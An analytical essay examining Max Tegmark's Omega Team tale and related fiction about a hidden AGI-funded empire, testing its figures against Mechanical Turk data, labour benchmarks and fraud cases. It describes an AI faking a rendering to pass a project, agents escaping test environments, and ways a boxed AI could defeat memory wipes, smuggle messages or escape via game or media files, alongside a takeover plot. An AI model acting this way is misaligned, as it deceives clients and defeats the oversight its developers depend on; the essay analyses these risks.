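# Stories of a secret team that uses AGI to build a hidden business empire

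## The stories and the steps they share

A handful of stories published since 1941 share much the same plot. A few people get hold of a mind, or a population of minds, far more capable than anyone else's. They tell nobody and use what it produces to gain money or power through companies and front men that outsiders don't connect with them.

The fullest of these stories is "The Tale of the Omega Team", the prelude to *Life 3.0* (2017), a non-fiction book on the future of artificial intelligence by the MIT professor Max Tegmark. The science magazine *Nautilus* published a slightly shorter version as "The Last Invention of Man". Tegmark's story differs from the older ones in giving hours, prices, rates of return and daily revenues, so readers can check the arithmetic and compare each step with real computers, markets and company law.

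The Omegas' goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Narrow AI does only one kind of task. The Omegas' machine starts much closer to narrow AI than most summaries suggest, and they begin making money with it well before it becomes general.

### Who the Omegas are and why they hide

The Omegas are a research team inside a technology company that makes its money from commercial uses of narrow AI. Most of the company's other employees see them as likeable dreamers who are decades away from their goal, a reputation the Omegas have cultivated. In fact, they are close to finishing Prometheus, an AI that is very good at programming other AI systems but still lags far behind people in many areas, including social skills.

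The Omegas work in secret because their chief executive, who handpicked them, warns that if powerful governments found out, they would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal the code. The Omegas go ahead anyway because they believe that someone less idealistic will otherwise build AGI first. Tegmark compares them to the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project. Later, the team also has a commercial reason for secrecy. It invents better computer hardware and keeps it off the market to avoid helping competitors.

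The Omegas' goals are less clear. The chief executive chose ambitious, idealistic people committed to helping humanity. Later in the story, Tegmark says outright that the next step of the plan is taking over the world. The Omegas' media then push seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Their underlying purpose is to erode every existing centre of power, from governments to the old business elite. The story ends on the question of what the team intends to do with the world once in control, which Tegmark leaves unanswered.

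### Boxing

The Omegas fear both governments and Prometheus. They don't know how its goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they box it. Boxing means confining an AI, or the programs it writes, so that only narrow, checked outputs reach the outside world.

In the tale, Prometheus runs in a locked server room with no internet connection and learns from a stored copy of much of the web. It outputs only messages and documents, which go to a computer that the Omegas control.

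Programs that Prometheus writes for use elsewhere are a separate problem, because nobody on the team can fully understand them. The Omegas run them inside a virtual machine (a program that simulates a computer) called Pandora's Box. The simulated computer has no keyboard, screen, loudspeakers or network. To transcribe a recording, a program takes in one audio file and produces one text file. After each file, the box's whole memory is wiped and the program starts again from a fresh copy, so it can't carry anything over to the next job.

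This caution limits what the Omegas sell. They can release a film or a page of text because people can look at it and understand what it is. People can't do that with a large program running freely on a customer's computer, so the Omegas give up some very profitable markets.

### The timeline

Tegmark dates the events of the opening weekend almost to the hour, but those after the first three months only loosely. In the table below, microwork means small, standardised online tasks paid by the task, such as labelling images. A shell company is a registered company that does little business of its own but can be used to hold assets or contracts.

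| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Months before launch | The Omegas open thousands of accounts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for microwork, under invented names, and set up shell companies |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Prometheus starts redesigning itself, while the team's families believe everyone is at a corporate retreat |
| Friday, 2 p.m. | Version 5 far exceeds the team's performance benchmarks |
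| Friday night | Version 10 begins microwork; the money doubles every eight hours, up to a ceiling of about $1 million a day |
| Sunday night | The team watches Prometheus's first film, an animated comedy that cost most of that day's $1 million to render |
| The next Friday | A media site opens with three animated series of three episodes each, the first episode free and the others 49 cents |
| One month after the site opens | Revenue reaches $10 million a day |
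| Two months | The site overtakes Netflix |
| Three months | Revenue passes $100 million a day |
| Within a year | The Omegas add free news channels that carry no advertising |
| Within two years | Their engineers build better computer hardware than the world has ever seen, for Prometheus alone |
| About two years | The news channels turn from winning trust to changing opinions |
| Later, with no date | Parties with the Omegas' slogans win elections in nation after nation, and an alliance of Omega companies takes on the role of a world government |

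### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Everything below the third row of that table depends on the first day. At nine in the morning, Prometheus is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, but vastly faster. By nightfall it has reached version 10. The Omegas bet on AI programming alone because they accepted an argument that the British mathematician Irving John Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

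Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than its own designers could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", the phrase from which the magazine version of the Omega tale takes its title. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers condenses the idea into a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

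Gizmodo was too generous in calling Good's passage a "simple and elegant proof". If we accept Good's definition, the machine is better than people at designing machines, but the chain of improvements may still stop or go slowly, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

A toy calculation shows the gap. Suppose the first redesign takes one hour, each version works *r* times as fast as the one before, and each redesign takes *h* times as much work as the last. The *n*th redesign then takes (*h*/*r*)ⁿ⁻¹ hours. Getting from version 1 to version 10 takes nine redesigns. If speed doubles each time while the work grows by half (*r* = 2, *h* = 1.5), the nine take a total of about 3.7 hours, and even an endless series would finish within four. If the work instead grows by a factor of 2.5, the nine take almost 26 hours, and each one takes longer than the last. The first case is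 an explosion and the second is a slowdown, and Good's definition doesn't determine which one happens.

Tegmark's version numbers fall between the two. Prometheus finishes version 2 in the first hour, reaches version 5 four hours later and version 10 by nightfall. If each whole number stands for one redesign, the pace is fairly steady, at about one an hour. The acceleration the Omegas notice would then have to come from larger improvements between versions.

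Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Tegmark quotes this condition in full, but organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the quotation just before it. The condition matters a good deal to the Omega tale, in which the team boxes its AI because it can't count on the AI to be docile.

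The idea of an intelligence explosion is a little older than Good's famous 1965 paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments about AI, traces Good's version back to 1959. It also quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought that machines would before long outstrip human powers and should at some stage be expected to take control. Good's 1965 paper spends about four of its roughly fifty pages on ultraintelligent machines and their value, and much of the rest on meaning, information retrieval and a theory of how groups of brain cells work together. It opens, though, with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The Omegas are in a hurry for a different reason, because they fear whoever comes second.

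### A prompt for discussion, and a version with real names

Tegmark uses the tale to raise questions about the real future with AI and doesn't present it as a forecast. In the closing note that Nautilus printed with it, he sets it beside that future, which he calls another tale, "one that's not fictional and not yet written". He asks readers whether "something remotely like the Omega story" could "actually occur", whether they would want it to, how AI should affect jobs, laws and weapons over the coming decade, and how they would write the ending. He gives the plot no probability or calendar year, and he finishes by calling the future "a tale for us to write". The magazine's own line under the headline, "How AI might take over the world", sounds more like a prediction than anything in his note.

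Tegmark leaves readers to work out whether his story could happen, but the question can be answered at least in part. Readers can check the story's numbers, and its steps still have to work even if it is treated as a thought experiment.

*AGI achieved internally* (Thompson, 2023), a web page by the AI consultant and writer Alan D. Thompson, reproduces most of the prelude and lets readers switch to the names of real AI companies. The OpenAI setting changes the Omegas to OpenAI and Prometheus to GPT-7. The Google DeepMind setting changes Prometheus to Gemini 5, and a third setting restores the original names. GPT-7 and Gemini 5 were both hypothetical at the time.

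Between the paragraphs, Thompson added notes linking the plot to products and experiments of 2023. Next to the Omegas' first film, he mentioned machine-made episodes of *The Flintstones* and *South Park*. Next to their multilingual series, he mentioned a new voice-dubbing service from the company ElevenLabs. Where the story describes Pandora's Box, he noted that GPT-4's tool for running code already gave each conversation its own virtual machine. Where the Omegas refuse Prometheus an internet connection, he noted that many models, including GPT-4, now had access to the web. This last note is the most telling, because the Omegas treat disconnection as the most basic precaution, while real developers were selling web access as a feature by 2023.

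However, Thompson's notes are nearly all about what machines can do. He adds nothing about the shell companies, the invented film suppliers or the patents filed through proxies, and he cut the seven slogans and the election victories from the text. The new names also make the plot less plausible. The Omegas are safe because their own colleagues think they are decades from success, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had roughly the opposite reputation in 2023. If a media company had appeared from nowhere with endless cheap, excellent animation, people would have thought of those two companies at once.

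### Five relatives of the tale

In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a biochemist alone on an island breeds tiny beings that live much faster than humans, and his banker brings their inventions to the world. The hidden source and the respectable front man both fit the pattern, but the biochemist has no interest in wealth, and the banker tries to turn the secret into an empire.

In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), three conspirators in a lunar colony keep secret that the colony's main computer has become self-aware and is helping them. The computer also poses as their movement's chairman, a man who doesn't exist. The conspirators don't own the computer, though, and they want independence from Earth rather than a business.

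Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" (2003) comes closest to the Omegas' microwork. A professor runs digital copies of human minds at enormous speed, has them answer customers' emails and mark exams, and resets them before they work out where they are. Vinge tells the story from the copies' point of view, and the professor almost never appears.

The billionaire in *Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is already rich when the story starts, and he spends his fortune on creating AI rather than using AI to make it. He evolves conscious beings inside a privately owned processor, hoping to stay ahead of his rivals, but the beings eventually escape and take the hardware with them. Much like the Omegas, he justifies the project by saying that someone with worse intentions will do it if he doesn't. A researcher he is trying to hire asks how his project would stop that person. He answers that whoever succeeds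 first will be unstoppable, as the Omegas also assume, and she turns the job down.

The film *Transcendence* (2014) is the only related story that Tegmark names. Some of the Omegas remember that the AI in the film made its first millions on the stock market, a line that Thompson keeps but the magazine text lacks. That AI is the copied mind of a dying scientist and directs the plan itself, whereas the Omegas keep every decision about money and people under human control, or at least believe they do.

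### The shared steps

Together, the stories contain six steps. None of the five older stories has all six, and even the Omega tale has little detail on the last.

1. **A first income.** The owners need money that doesn't require explaining the machine to anyone. For the Omegas this is microwork.
2. **A scalable product.** The first source soon runs into a ceiling, so they need something that can grow by a factor of a hundred or more. The Omegas consider trading, games and software before they settle on animated films.
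3. **Hidden ownership.** Someone has to sign contracts, hire staff and hold patents without leading anyone back to the owners. Sturgeon manages with one banker; Tegmark needs a worldwide web of companies and what he calls "a crack team of lawyers".
4. **A guarded secret.** The machine, the computers it runs on and the people who know about it all have to stay out of sight, for years in the Omegas' case.
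5. **A lasting lead.** Nobody else may build a comparable machine in the meantime. Egan's billionaire worries about this constantly. The Omegas hardly mention it after launch, and the economist Robin Hanson has doubted that one small team could pull so far ahead of everyone else.
6. **Disclosure.** Sooner or later the owners announce what they have, or somebody finds out. Tegmark skips the scene. The nearest he comes is a passing remark that the buyers of failing news channels "later turned out" to be under the Omegas' control, and he doesn't mention who discovered it or what happened next.

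## Earning the first money from online microwork

The Omegas earn their first money from microwork on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so they don't have to ask their company's chief financial officer for cash. On the site, which opened in 2005, businesses and researchers, known as requesters, posted tasks that people around the world did for a few cents each. Requesters never met the workers, so an AI that did the tasks well could pass for a person.

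In the version Nautilus printed, Prometheus can do about half of the site's task categories acceptably by Friday night. For each of these categories, it writes a small program that does only that kind of task. The Omegas run these programs under their invented names, on computers rented from Amazon's cloud division. Requesters pay after about eight hours. Every dollar spent on computing brings in a little over two dollars, which the Omegas immediately spend on more computing.

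Tegmark jokes that Amazon doesn't know such a profitable trade exists between two of its own divisions. But Amazon only passes on money from the requesters, so the scheme can't grow beyond what requesters want to spend, however clever Prometheus becomes.

### Doubling every eight hours

Tegmark's figures of 9% growth an hour and eightfold growth a day agree with each other. A sum that doubles every eight hours grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 1.09, each hour, and three doublings a day multiply it by eight.

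He doesn't say how much the team starts with, but we can work it out. From nine on Friday evening to nine on Sunday evening is 48 hours, or six doublings, which multiply the stake by 64. To have $1 million by then, the Omegas need $15,625 on Friday. If they instead need a profit of $1 million over the last 24 hours, they need about $17,900, because the last three rounds bring in profits of 8, 16 and 32 times the original stake. Starting a few hours earlier lowers the figure, but it stays between roughly $10,000 and $20,000, which a team inside a rich company could find without raising suspicion.

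The eight-hour wait for payment is harder to believe. According to Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the notice that has replaced the site, requesters normally had 30 days to approve or reject finished work, after which approval was automatic. Workers then received their earnings on a transfer schedule. Some requesters may well have approved work within hours, but the Omegas had no way to hurry the rest. The six doublings would take six weeks if each round took a week, or six months if each took the full 30 days. Monthly billing would help the Omegas, since Amazon's cloud division usually bills that way and they could run up a large bill before paying it.

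Growth at this rate also can't last long in any market. Starting from $1 million and multiplying by eight each day, the Omegas' money would exceed the world's annual output, a little over $110 trillion, in about nine days. Tegmark therefore caps their earnings from microwork at about $1 million a day, the most they can make there without drawing attention.

### How much money the platform held

Amazon didn't publish what requesters spent, so we have to check that ceiling using workers' earnings. We can calculate a day's pay for the whole site by multiplying the number of people working at any one time by their hourly earnings, then by 24.

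The best source on the number of workers is Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*. They posted a 30-second survey on the site every 15 minutes for 28 months and paid five cents per response. Only one worker could take each survey, and nobody could respond more than once in 30 days. The surveys reached 39,461 different workers.

The researchers estimated the total number of workers from the survey respondents with a method that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist catches and marks some animals, releases them, then catches a second batch and counts how many are already marked. If the first catch is *n*₁, the second is *n*₂ and *m* animals appear in both, the population is about *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. The survey reached 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, with 593 in both, which gives a total of about 13,400 workers.

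That is far too low, because the method assumes that every worker is equally likely to respond. A few keen people responded again and again, so the two groups overlapped too much. After allowing for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 178,800 people had been available over the whole period, most of whom turned up rarely. A more cautious method gave a minimum of 97,579. They estimated that about 2,450 were available at any given moment.

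*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured pay using records from a browser add-on that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The add-on logged 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and 2017, including unpaid time on tasks that workers abandoned. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average, but low-paying requesters posted much more of the work.

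Here is what 2,450 people working around the clock would earn at each of these rates.

| Hourly rate | What the rate measures | Pay per day for the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| $1.77 | Median worker | about $104,000 |
| $3.13 | Mean worker | about $184,000 |
| $6.19 | Mean if unpaid time is ignored | about $364,000 |
| $11.58 | Average requester, however little work they posted | about $681,000 |

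Even the last row, which is certainly too high as an average for all work, falls short of $1 million.

Difallah and colleagues got the 2,450 by multiplying the population by the average chance that a worker would appear in a month's survey responses. But a survey with one place every 15 minutes has room for only 2,880 people in 30 days, so the result may reflect the size of the survey more than the number of people working at once. The real number could be quite different.

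The pay records allow a second estimate that doesn't use it. The workers whom Hara and colleagues followed earned an average of $95.96 over an average of 69.6 days, or about $1.38 a day. If all 178,800 people had earned that, the site would have paid out about $247,000 a day. This is probably too high, since the 178,800 were never all on the site at once, and people who install a tool to track their wages are likely to be keener than most.

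The whole market was probably worth a few hundred thousand dollars a day at most when Tegmark was writing. The Omegas need more than the whole market. They earn about two dollars for each dollar they spend, so to make $1 million in profit they have to take in nearly $2 million, from only half of the task categories.

A smaller ceiling on earnings would change the story. If the market were worth $200,000 a day and Prometheus could do half of the work, the Omegas could take in at most $100,000 a day, or about $33,000 every eight hours. Producing that much work would cost them under $17,000 in computing, which is roughly the stake they started with on Friday. They would reach the ceiling in the first round, so the repeated doubling in the story would never happen.

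The Omegas would still make about $50,000 a day and could save the $1 million for their first film in about three weeks. But they would have to take every available task in half of the site's categories, and human workers would have noticed. Many discussed their pay on the forum Turker Nation, and some lived on the income. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home. If the Omegas took only a tenth of those tasks to avoid attention, saving for the film would take more than six months.

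### Thousands of invented workers

Each account's income would also have to look ordinary. If 5,000 invented workers shared nearly $2 million a day, each would earn almost $400, while a real person on the mean wage would make about $25 in an eight-hour day. To match that, the Omegas would need nearly 80,000 accounts, not far below the lowest estimate for the site's entire population.

The Omegas would also have to register these accounts without causing a visible jump in new workers. An average of 5,906 new US workers joined each month between 2016 and 2020, according to CloudResearch's *Five Years of Mechanical Turk Data in Five Figures*. Eighty thousand accounts would be more than a year's worth of new US workers. With the smaller ceiling of $100,000 a day, the Omegas would need only about 4,000 accounts. Registering those over six months would add around 11% to the normal flow. Tegmark's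 "thousands" of accounts would therefore suit a much smaller business than the one he describes.

A few very busy accounts might also have gone unnoticed, since one worker in the pay records completed 107,432 tasks, while the median worker did about 128. But every account needed a way to receive payment, and Amazon issued tax documents to its workers. Thousands of fake workers would have left a long trail of payments back to the same few owners. Collecting the money would be much harder than doing the work, and Tegmark doesn't explain how the Omegas do it.

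### The site closes

Nobody can try the plan on Mechanical Turk now, because the service closed on September 30, 2026. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers on July 30, as reported in The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026). It announced the closure on August 25.

Amazon said only that it had made the decision after an assessment. PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026) quotes Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, as saying the site had been "in decline". She thought Amazon had put less into it as other data-labelling services appeared and workers moved to them. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer companies that recruit people to help train AI models.

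There is little evidence that AI killed the site, but it has clearly removed the reason for the Omegas' profit. They could charge human prices for machine work because nobody else had the machine. Today, a business that wants a recording transcribed can use a commercial AI service itself, so it has no reason to pay a stranger twice the cost of the computing. The exception is work for which the buyer specifically wants a human, such as answering surveys or judging what an AI has written, and someone who secretly uses an AI for that work is selling the buyer something worthless.

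### Machine answers that pass as human

By 2023, some workers on Mechanical Turk were using AI to do their paid tasks, as the Omegas do on a larger scale. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), paid workers there to summarise medical abstracts. They recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from human-written ones. Using both methods, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

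The study covered only 44 workers doing one task, but Mint gives the upper figure as though it applied to the site's workers in general. The task was summarising, which people are likely to hand to a chatbot, so the result is little guide to how many used AI for other work, such as labelling images. The study does show that ordinary people with a public chatbot could sell its output as their own, and that catching them took researchers with special tools.

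Those workers were real people who sometimes cheated. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested something closer to the Omegas' programs, an AI respondent that completes entire surveys on its own. It has an invented age, income, education and other traits, remembers its earlier answers, and tries to respond as such a person would. It passed 99.8% of the questions that researchers often include to catch bots and careless people.

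Each completed survey cost about five cents in AI fees, while a human respondent typically gets about $1.50. Tegmark was too cautious in giving the Omegas a return of two dollars for every dollar spent, since these figures imply a return of thirty dollars with technology anyone could buy in 2025.

However, Westwood tested only whether a program could get through a survey, not whether someone could sign up thousands of such respondents with a survey company and withdraw their earnings for months. The Omegas would also have to get past checks that the company can run without reading any answers, such as looking for accounts that share a bank account or a device, or that always answer too quickly.

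### Larger jobs

If small tasks don't bring in enough, the team can try bigger ones. Tasks in Hara and colleagues' records paid about seven cents on average, so earning $1 million would take more than 13 million of them. Freelance projects can pay hundreds of dollars each.

The best test of whether AI can do such projects is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that the researchers selected from past work they bought from freelancers, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, and the average was about $633.

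An AI gets the client's original instructions and files and must complete the work by itself. Trained human judges then compare the result with what the professional delivered. A project counts as a success only if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that succeed, and the best system at the benchmark's launch scored 2.5%.

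It has risen quickly since then. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July 2026. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has no scores yet for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best current system may well score higher.

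If Fable 5 attempted every project and its successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive ones, it would earn about $100 per attempt (15.8% of $633). The testers allowed it to spend up to $150 per project. It would lose money if it spent the full budget each time, and it would take in about $1.33 for each dollar spent if it used half. Both returns are far below the Omegas', even before accounting for complaints from clients about the 84% of projects it would fail.

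The Omegas would reply that they only take tasks Prometheus does well. Today's AIs could try the same, and Scale Labs found that early successes were concentrated in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. But this only works if the AI or the team can tell good work from bad before submitting it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to reduce the need for human judges, and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a client would have seen immediately on opening it.

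The AIs did no worse on projects that took people longer. They did some jobs in minutes that take people hours, but couldn't do some work that a professional finishes quickly, such as writing down music by ear. So starting with the smallest tasks, as the Omegas do, isn't necessarily the easiest way to begin.

The index also leaves out much of what makes freelance work difficult. Its projects involve no conversations with clients, and it excludes back-end programming because its judging website can't easily handle such projects. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks in tests like this are so self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs.

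The research institute Epoch AI has tested AI models on messier work, using tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including newer versions of both, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This is a problem for anyone hoping to copy the Omegas, since clients rarely pay part of the price for work that is only partly right.

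### False workers on real payrolls

North Korea already earns money on the Omegas' scale by having thousands of skilled IT workers get remote jobs with foreign companies under false or stolen identities and send most of their pay to the government. In 2024, a UN panel of experts reported an estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year, or about $0.7 million to $1.6 million a day, which is close to Tegmark's ceiling. But earning this much takes a state and thousands of people, who work in salaried jobs rather than on tasks worth a few cents.

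The best-documented case involves Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped such workers appear to be in the United States. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme reached 309 American companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. That is roughly $250,000 per identity. FBI agents searched her home in 2023 and seized more than 90 computers, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

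Another case was discovered much faster. In 2024, the security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed a background check and four video interviews. As soon as his company laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software. KnowBe4's security staff noticed, and the company later learned that he was a North Korean using a stolen identity.

These cases partly support the tale. Hundreds of employers, some of them large, paid people they had never properly identified, and many did so for months. AI makes this easier. Anthropic reported in 2025 that some of the North Korean workers relied on its model Claude to get through interviews and then do the programming.

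The Chapman and KnowBe4 cases also suggest how the Omegas would get caught. The workers were exposed through computers, a helper in the wrong place and real people whose names appeared on other people's wages, not because their employers found their work was bad. The Omegas avoid some of this because their workers are software and can't be arrested, and because they invent names instead of stealing them. But an invented person has no history for an employer to check, so inventing names would fail for better-paid jobs, even though it is the safest method for seven-cent tasks.

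### Workers who don't know they are hidden

Vernor Vinge's "The Cookie Monster" avoids the need for false accounts. Dixie Mae Leigh has just started in customer support at Lotsatech, a technology company, when she receives an insulting email containing private details about her. She and a colleague, Victor, cross the company's campus to find out who sent it. Clues in the email lead them to a building where a graduate student called Ellen is marking exams for a professor, Gerry Reich, and in another building they meet a second Ellen.

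They must all be among the digital copies that Reich runs. Two more copies are researchers who work on physics for him in an underground laboratory. After each reset, the copies begin the same day again with no memory of the last one.

This arrangement is much better for the owner than the Omegas'. Customers know they are dealing with Lotsatech and expect somebody there to reply, so nobody has to invent thousands of workers or collect thousands of payments. Its weakness is that the workers can think, and the copies have learned to leave notes for their successors in a hidden file, the "cookie" of the title. Dixie Mae wrote the insulting email herself, and made it as offensive as she could so that the next Dixie Mae would be angry enough to follow the clues.

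Vinge's story also shows how the Omegas' wiping of their programs after every task can fail, even if each wipe erases everything in the program's memory. Any message that survives outside the copies' memory and reaches the next run gives them a kind of memory. To pass on a message this way, a transcription program in Pandora's Box would need its text to come back in a later recording. That is unlikely with short, unrelated tasks from thousands of requesters, but it would be much easier if the Omegas took on long projects in which clients send earlier work back for changes.

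## Software, games and trading as the next source of income

Microwork stops growing at about $1 million a day, so the Omegas need another source of income. They consider making games, music, films, software, books and inventions, and trading shares. They plan to start with whichever offers the highest rate of return, and computer games look like the obvious choice.

### Ranking by rate of return

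The Omegas expect Prometheus to make a hit game in 24 hours, using $1 million of rented computing, and to sell $250 million worth of copies in a week. That is almost exactly eight doublings in eight days, or about 3% an hour. The text in Nautilus calls this "slightly worse" than the 9% an hour from microwork, but over eight days, 9% an hour would multiply the investment by almost 17 million, while the game would multiply it by 250.

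Microwork can't grow like that, because it reaches its limit in the first weekend. So a rate of return is a poor way to rank products unless we also know how much money can be invested in each. After one successful game, the Omegas would have $250 million and the next game would cost only $1 million, so they would be short of customers rather than money.

The Omegas think they could make several games a day and earn $10 billion "without coming close to saturating the games market". A market is saturated when more output brings in little more income because demand is used up. Industry estimates put world spending on games at roughly $115 billion in 2017, or about $315 million a day. If the Omegas released one $250 million hit each day, they would soon be taking about four-fifths of that daily spending. They could earn $10 billion over a year without saturating the market, but not as fast as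 they expect.

The Omegas base their sales forecast on *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*, which according to the tale made more than $400 million in its first week. Skyrim had a famous publisher and a popular series behind it, whereas the Omegas would be selling a game by an unknown company, with Prometheus posing as enthusiastic players online.

Most new games find few players. About 19,000 games came out in 2025 on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and nearly half had fewer than ten reviews by the end of the year, according to the tracking site SteamDB. Prometheus could presumably make a better game than most of these, but people would still have to hear about it.

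In early 2025, the programmer Pieter Levels used AI to build a simple browser flight game. Within weeks, he reported earning about $87,000 a month, mostly from companies that paid to advertise inside the game. His existing audience of more than half a million followers on X helped a lot, but the Omegas can't promote anything under their own names.

### Trading

The team first considers trading, and nearly all its members have turned down jobs developing AI for hedge funds. They drop the idea partly because governments have restricted derivatives after a crash the year before. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. A call option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so a small stake can multiply many times if the share price jumps. Without derivatives or borrowed money, a trader can earn only what the shares gain.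 Even someone who made 1% every trading day would take a year to multiply their money by twelve.

The best-known real record is much lower than that. Renaissance Technologies, a secretive American firm that trades by computer, earned about 66% a year before fees in its Medallion fund between 1988 and 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. At that rate, the Omegas' first $1 million would earn $660,000 in a year, and $10 billion, roughly the size at which Renaissance capped the fund, would earn $6.6 billion. Trading is therefore a slow way for the Omegas to make their first fortune. It could be an excellent use for that fortune later, but they rank trading only once, when they are still poor.

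The fuller text that Thompson reproduces includes a criminal version of the plan. Prometheus could break into companies' computers, learn which shares were about to rise and tell the team which call options to buy. The Omegas reject this because it might attract attention, which is a sensible worry. In 2015, US authorities charged a group of hackers and traders who had made more than $100 million by stealing unpublished company announcements from newswires over about five years. The plan would also require Prometheus, or a program it had written, to act on the open internet, which the team is trying to prevent.

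Ordinary trading doesn't have that problem. Prometheus could list shares to buy and sell, and a person could read the list and place the orders. Few products would be easier to box, even if nobody understood why Prometheus had chosen those shares.

In *Transcendence*, the AI is a copy of a scientist's mind, and it isn't confined. Once online, it quickly makes a fortune on the markets. The scientist's wife, Evelyn, uses the money to buy up a run-down desert town and build an enormous data centre beneath it. Trading suits the plot because it needs no customers, staff or advertising and makes money almost at once. The film gives no reason to think the AI could take so much from the markets so quickly without anyone noticing.

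Real AI models have had mixed results with real money. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%, and the six together lost over a quarter of their money. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and all six models are now old. They also had no advantage like Prometheus's, since rival traders could use the same models.

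### Boxing decides the business plan

The Omegas give up on games when a cybersecurity specialist on the team points out that Prometheus might use one to escape. A game with elaborate graphics needs full access to the player's computer, so it can't run inside Pandora's Box. Even if it could, a curious player might take the code apart, find the box and try to see what was inside.

The same objection rules out most other software, a market Tegmark estimates at hundreds of billions of dollars, and leaves the team with films and text.

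The Omegas could instead have run the games on their own computers and sent players only the pictures and sound, as OnLive was already doing in 2010. Players would have sent back button presses and never received the code. This would have been expensive, and Prometheus's programs would have received a steady flow of outside input, but the inputs and outputs would have been fairly simple. Alternatively, people could have written the program that runs the game, and Prometheus could have supplied only the story, pictures and music, which are no harder to inspect than a film.

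A film's file could also be dangerous even if its story is harmless. The team can check the story by watching the film, but they can't see what the file will do to the software that plays it. In 2015, security researchers disclosed Stagefright, a group of Android flaws that let a specially made video file run an attacker's code on a phone. The Omegas could reduce this risk by using human-written software to convert every film into a new file, but Tegmark doesn't mention this step.

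The Omegas would also lose less by giving up games than they think. Tegmark puts the media company's revenue at $10 million a day after one month and $100 million a day after three. Suppose revenue climbs evenly to the first figure, grows by a steady percentage to the second, and then stays there. The company would take in its first $250 million after about 39 days, a month later than with the game, and would reach $10 billion after about five and a half months. With one hit game a day, the Omegas would reach $10 billion in seven weeks, but only by taking most of the world's spending on games. If they could capture only a tenth of that spending, reaching $10 billion would take more than ten months, longer than with films.

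A team in a hurry has to weigh the chance that a game lets Prometheus escape against the chance that a delay of up to four months lets a rival overtake it. If the Omegas consider both outcomes equally disastrous, they should stay with films whenever escape is the more likely of the two. Their caution makes sense if they believe that nobody else is close, but a team that thought a competitor was only weeks behind might well sell the games.

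Real AI companies have competitors close behind them and have mostly chosen to sell their AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presents a model that writes software and operates a computer for its user, without limits such as one file in and one file out. The Omegas' fear that their AI would escape is reasonable, since agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers in 2026.

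### More code, fewer finished products

The Omegas assume that if Prometheus can write much better software much faster, their income will grow to match. Researchers can now test a weaker form of this assumption by studying ordinary programmers who have started using AI.

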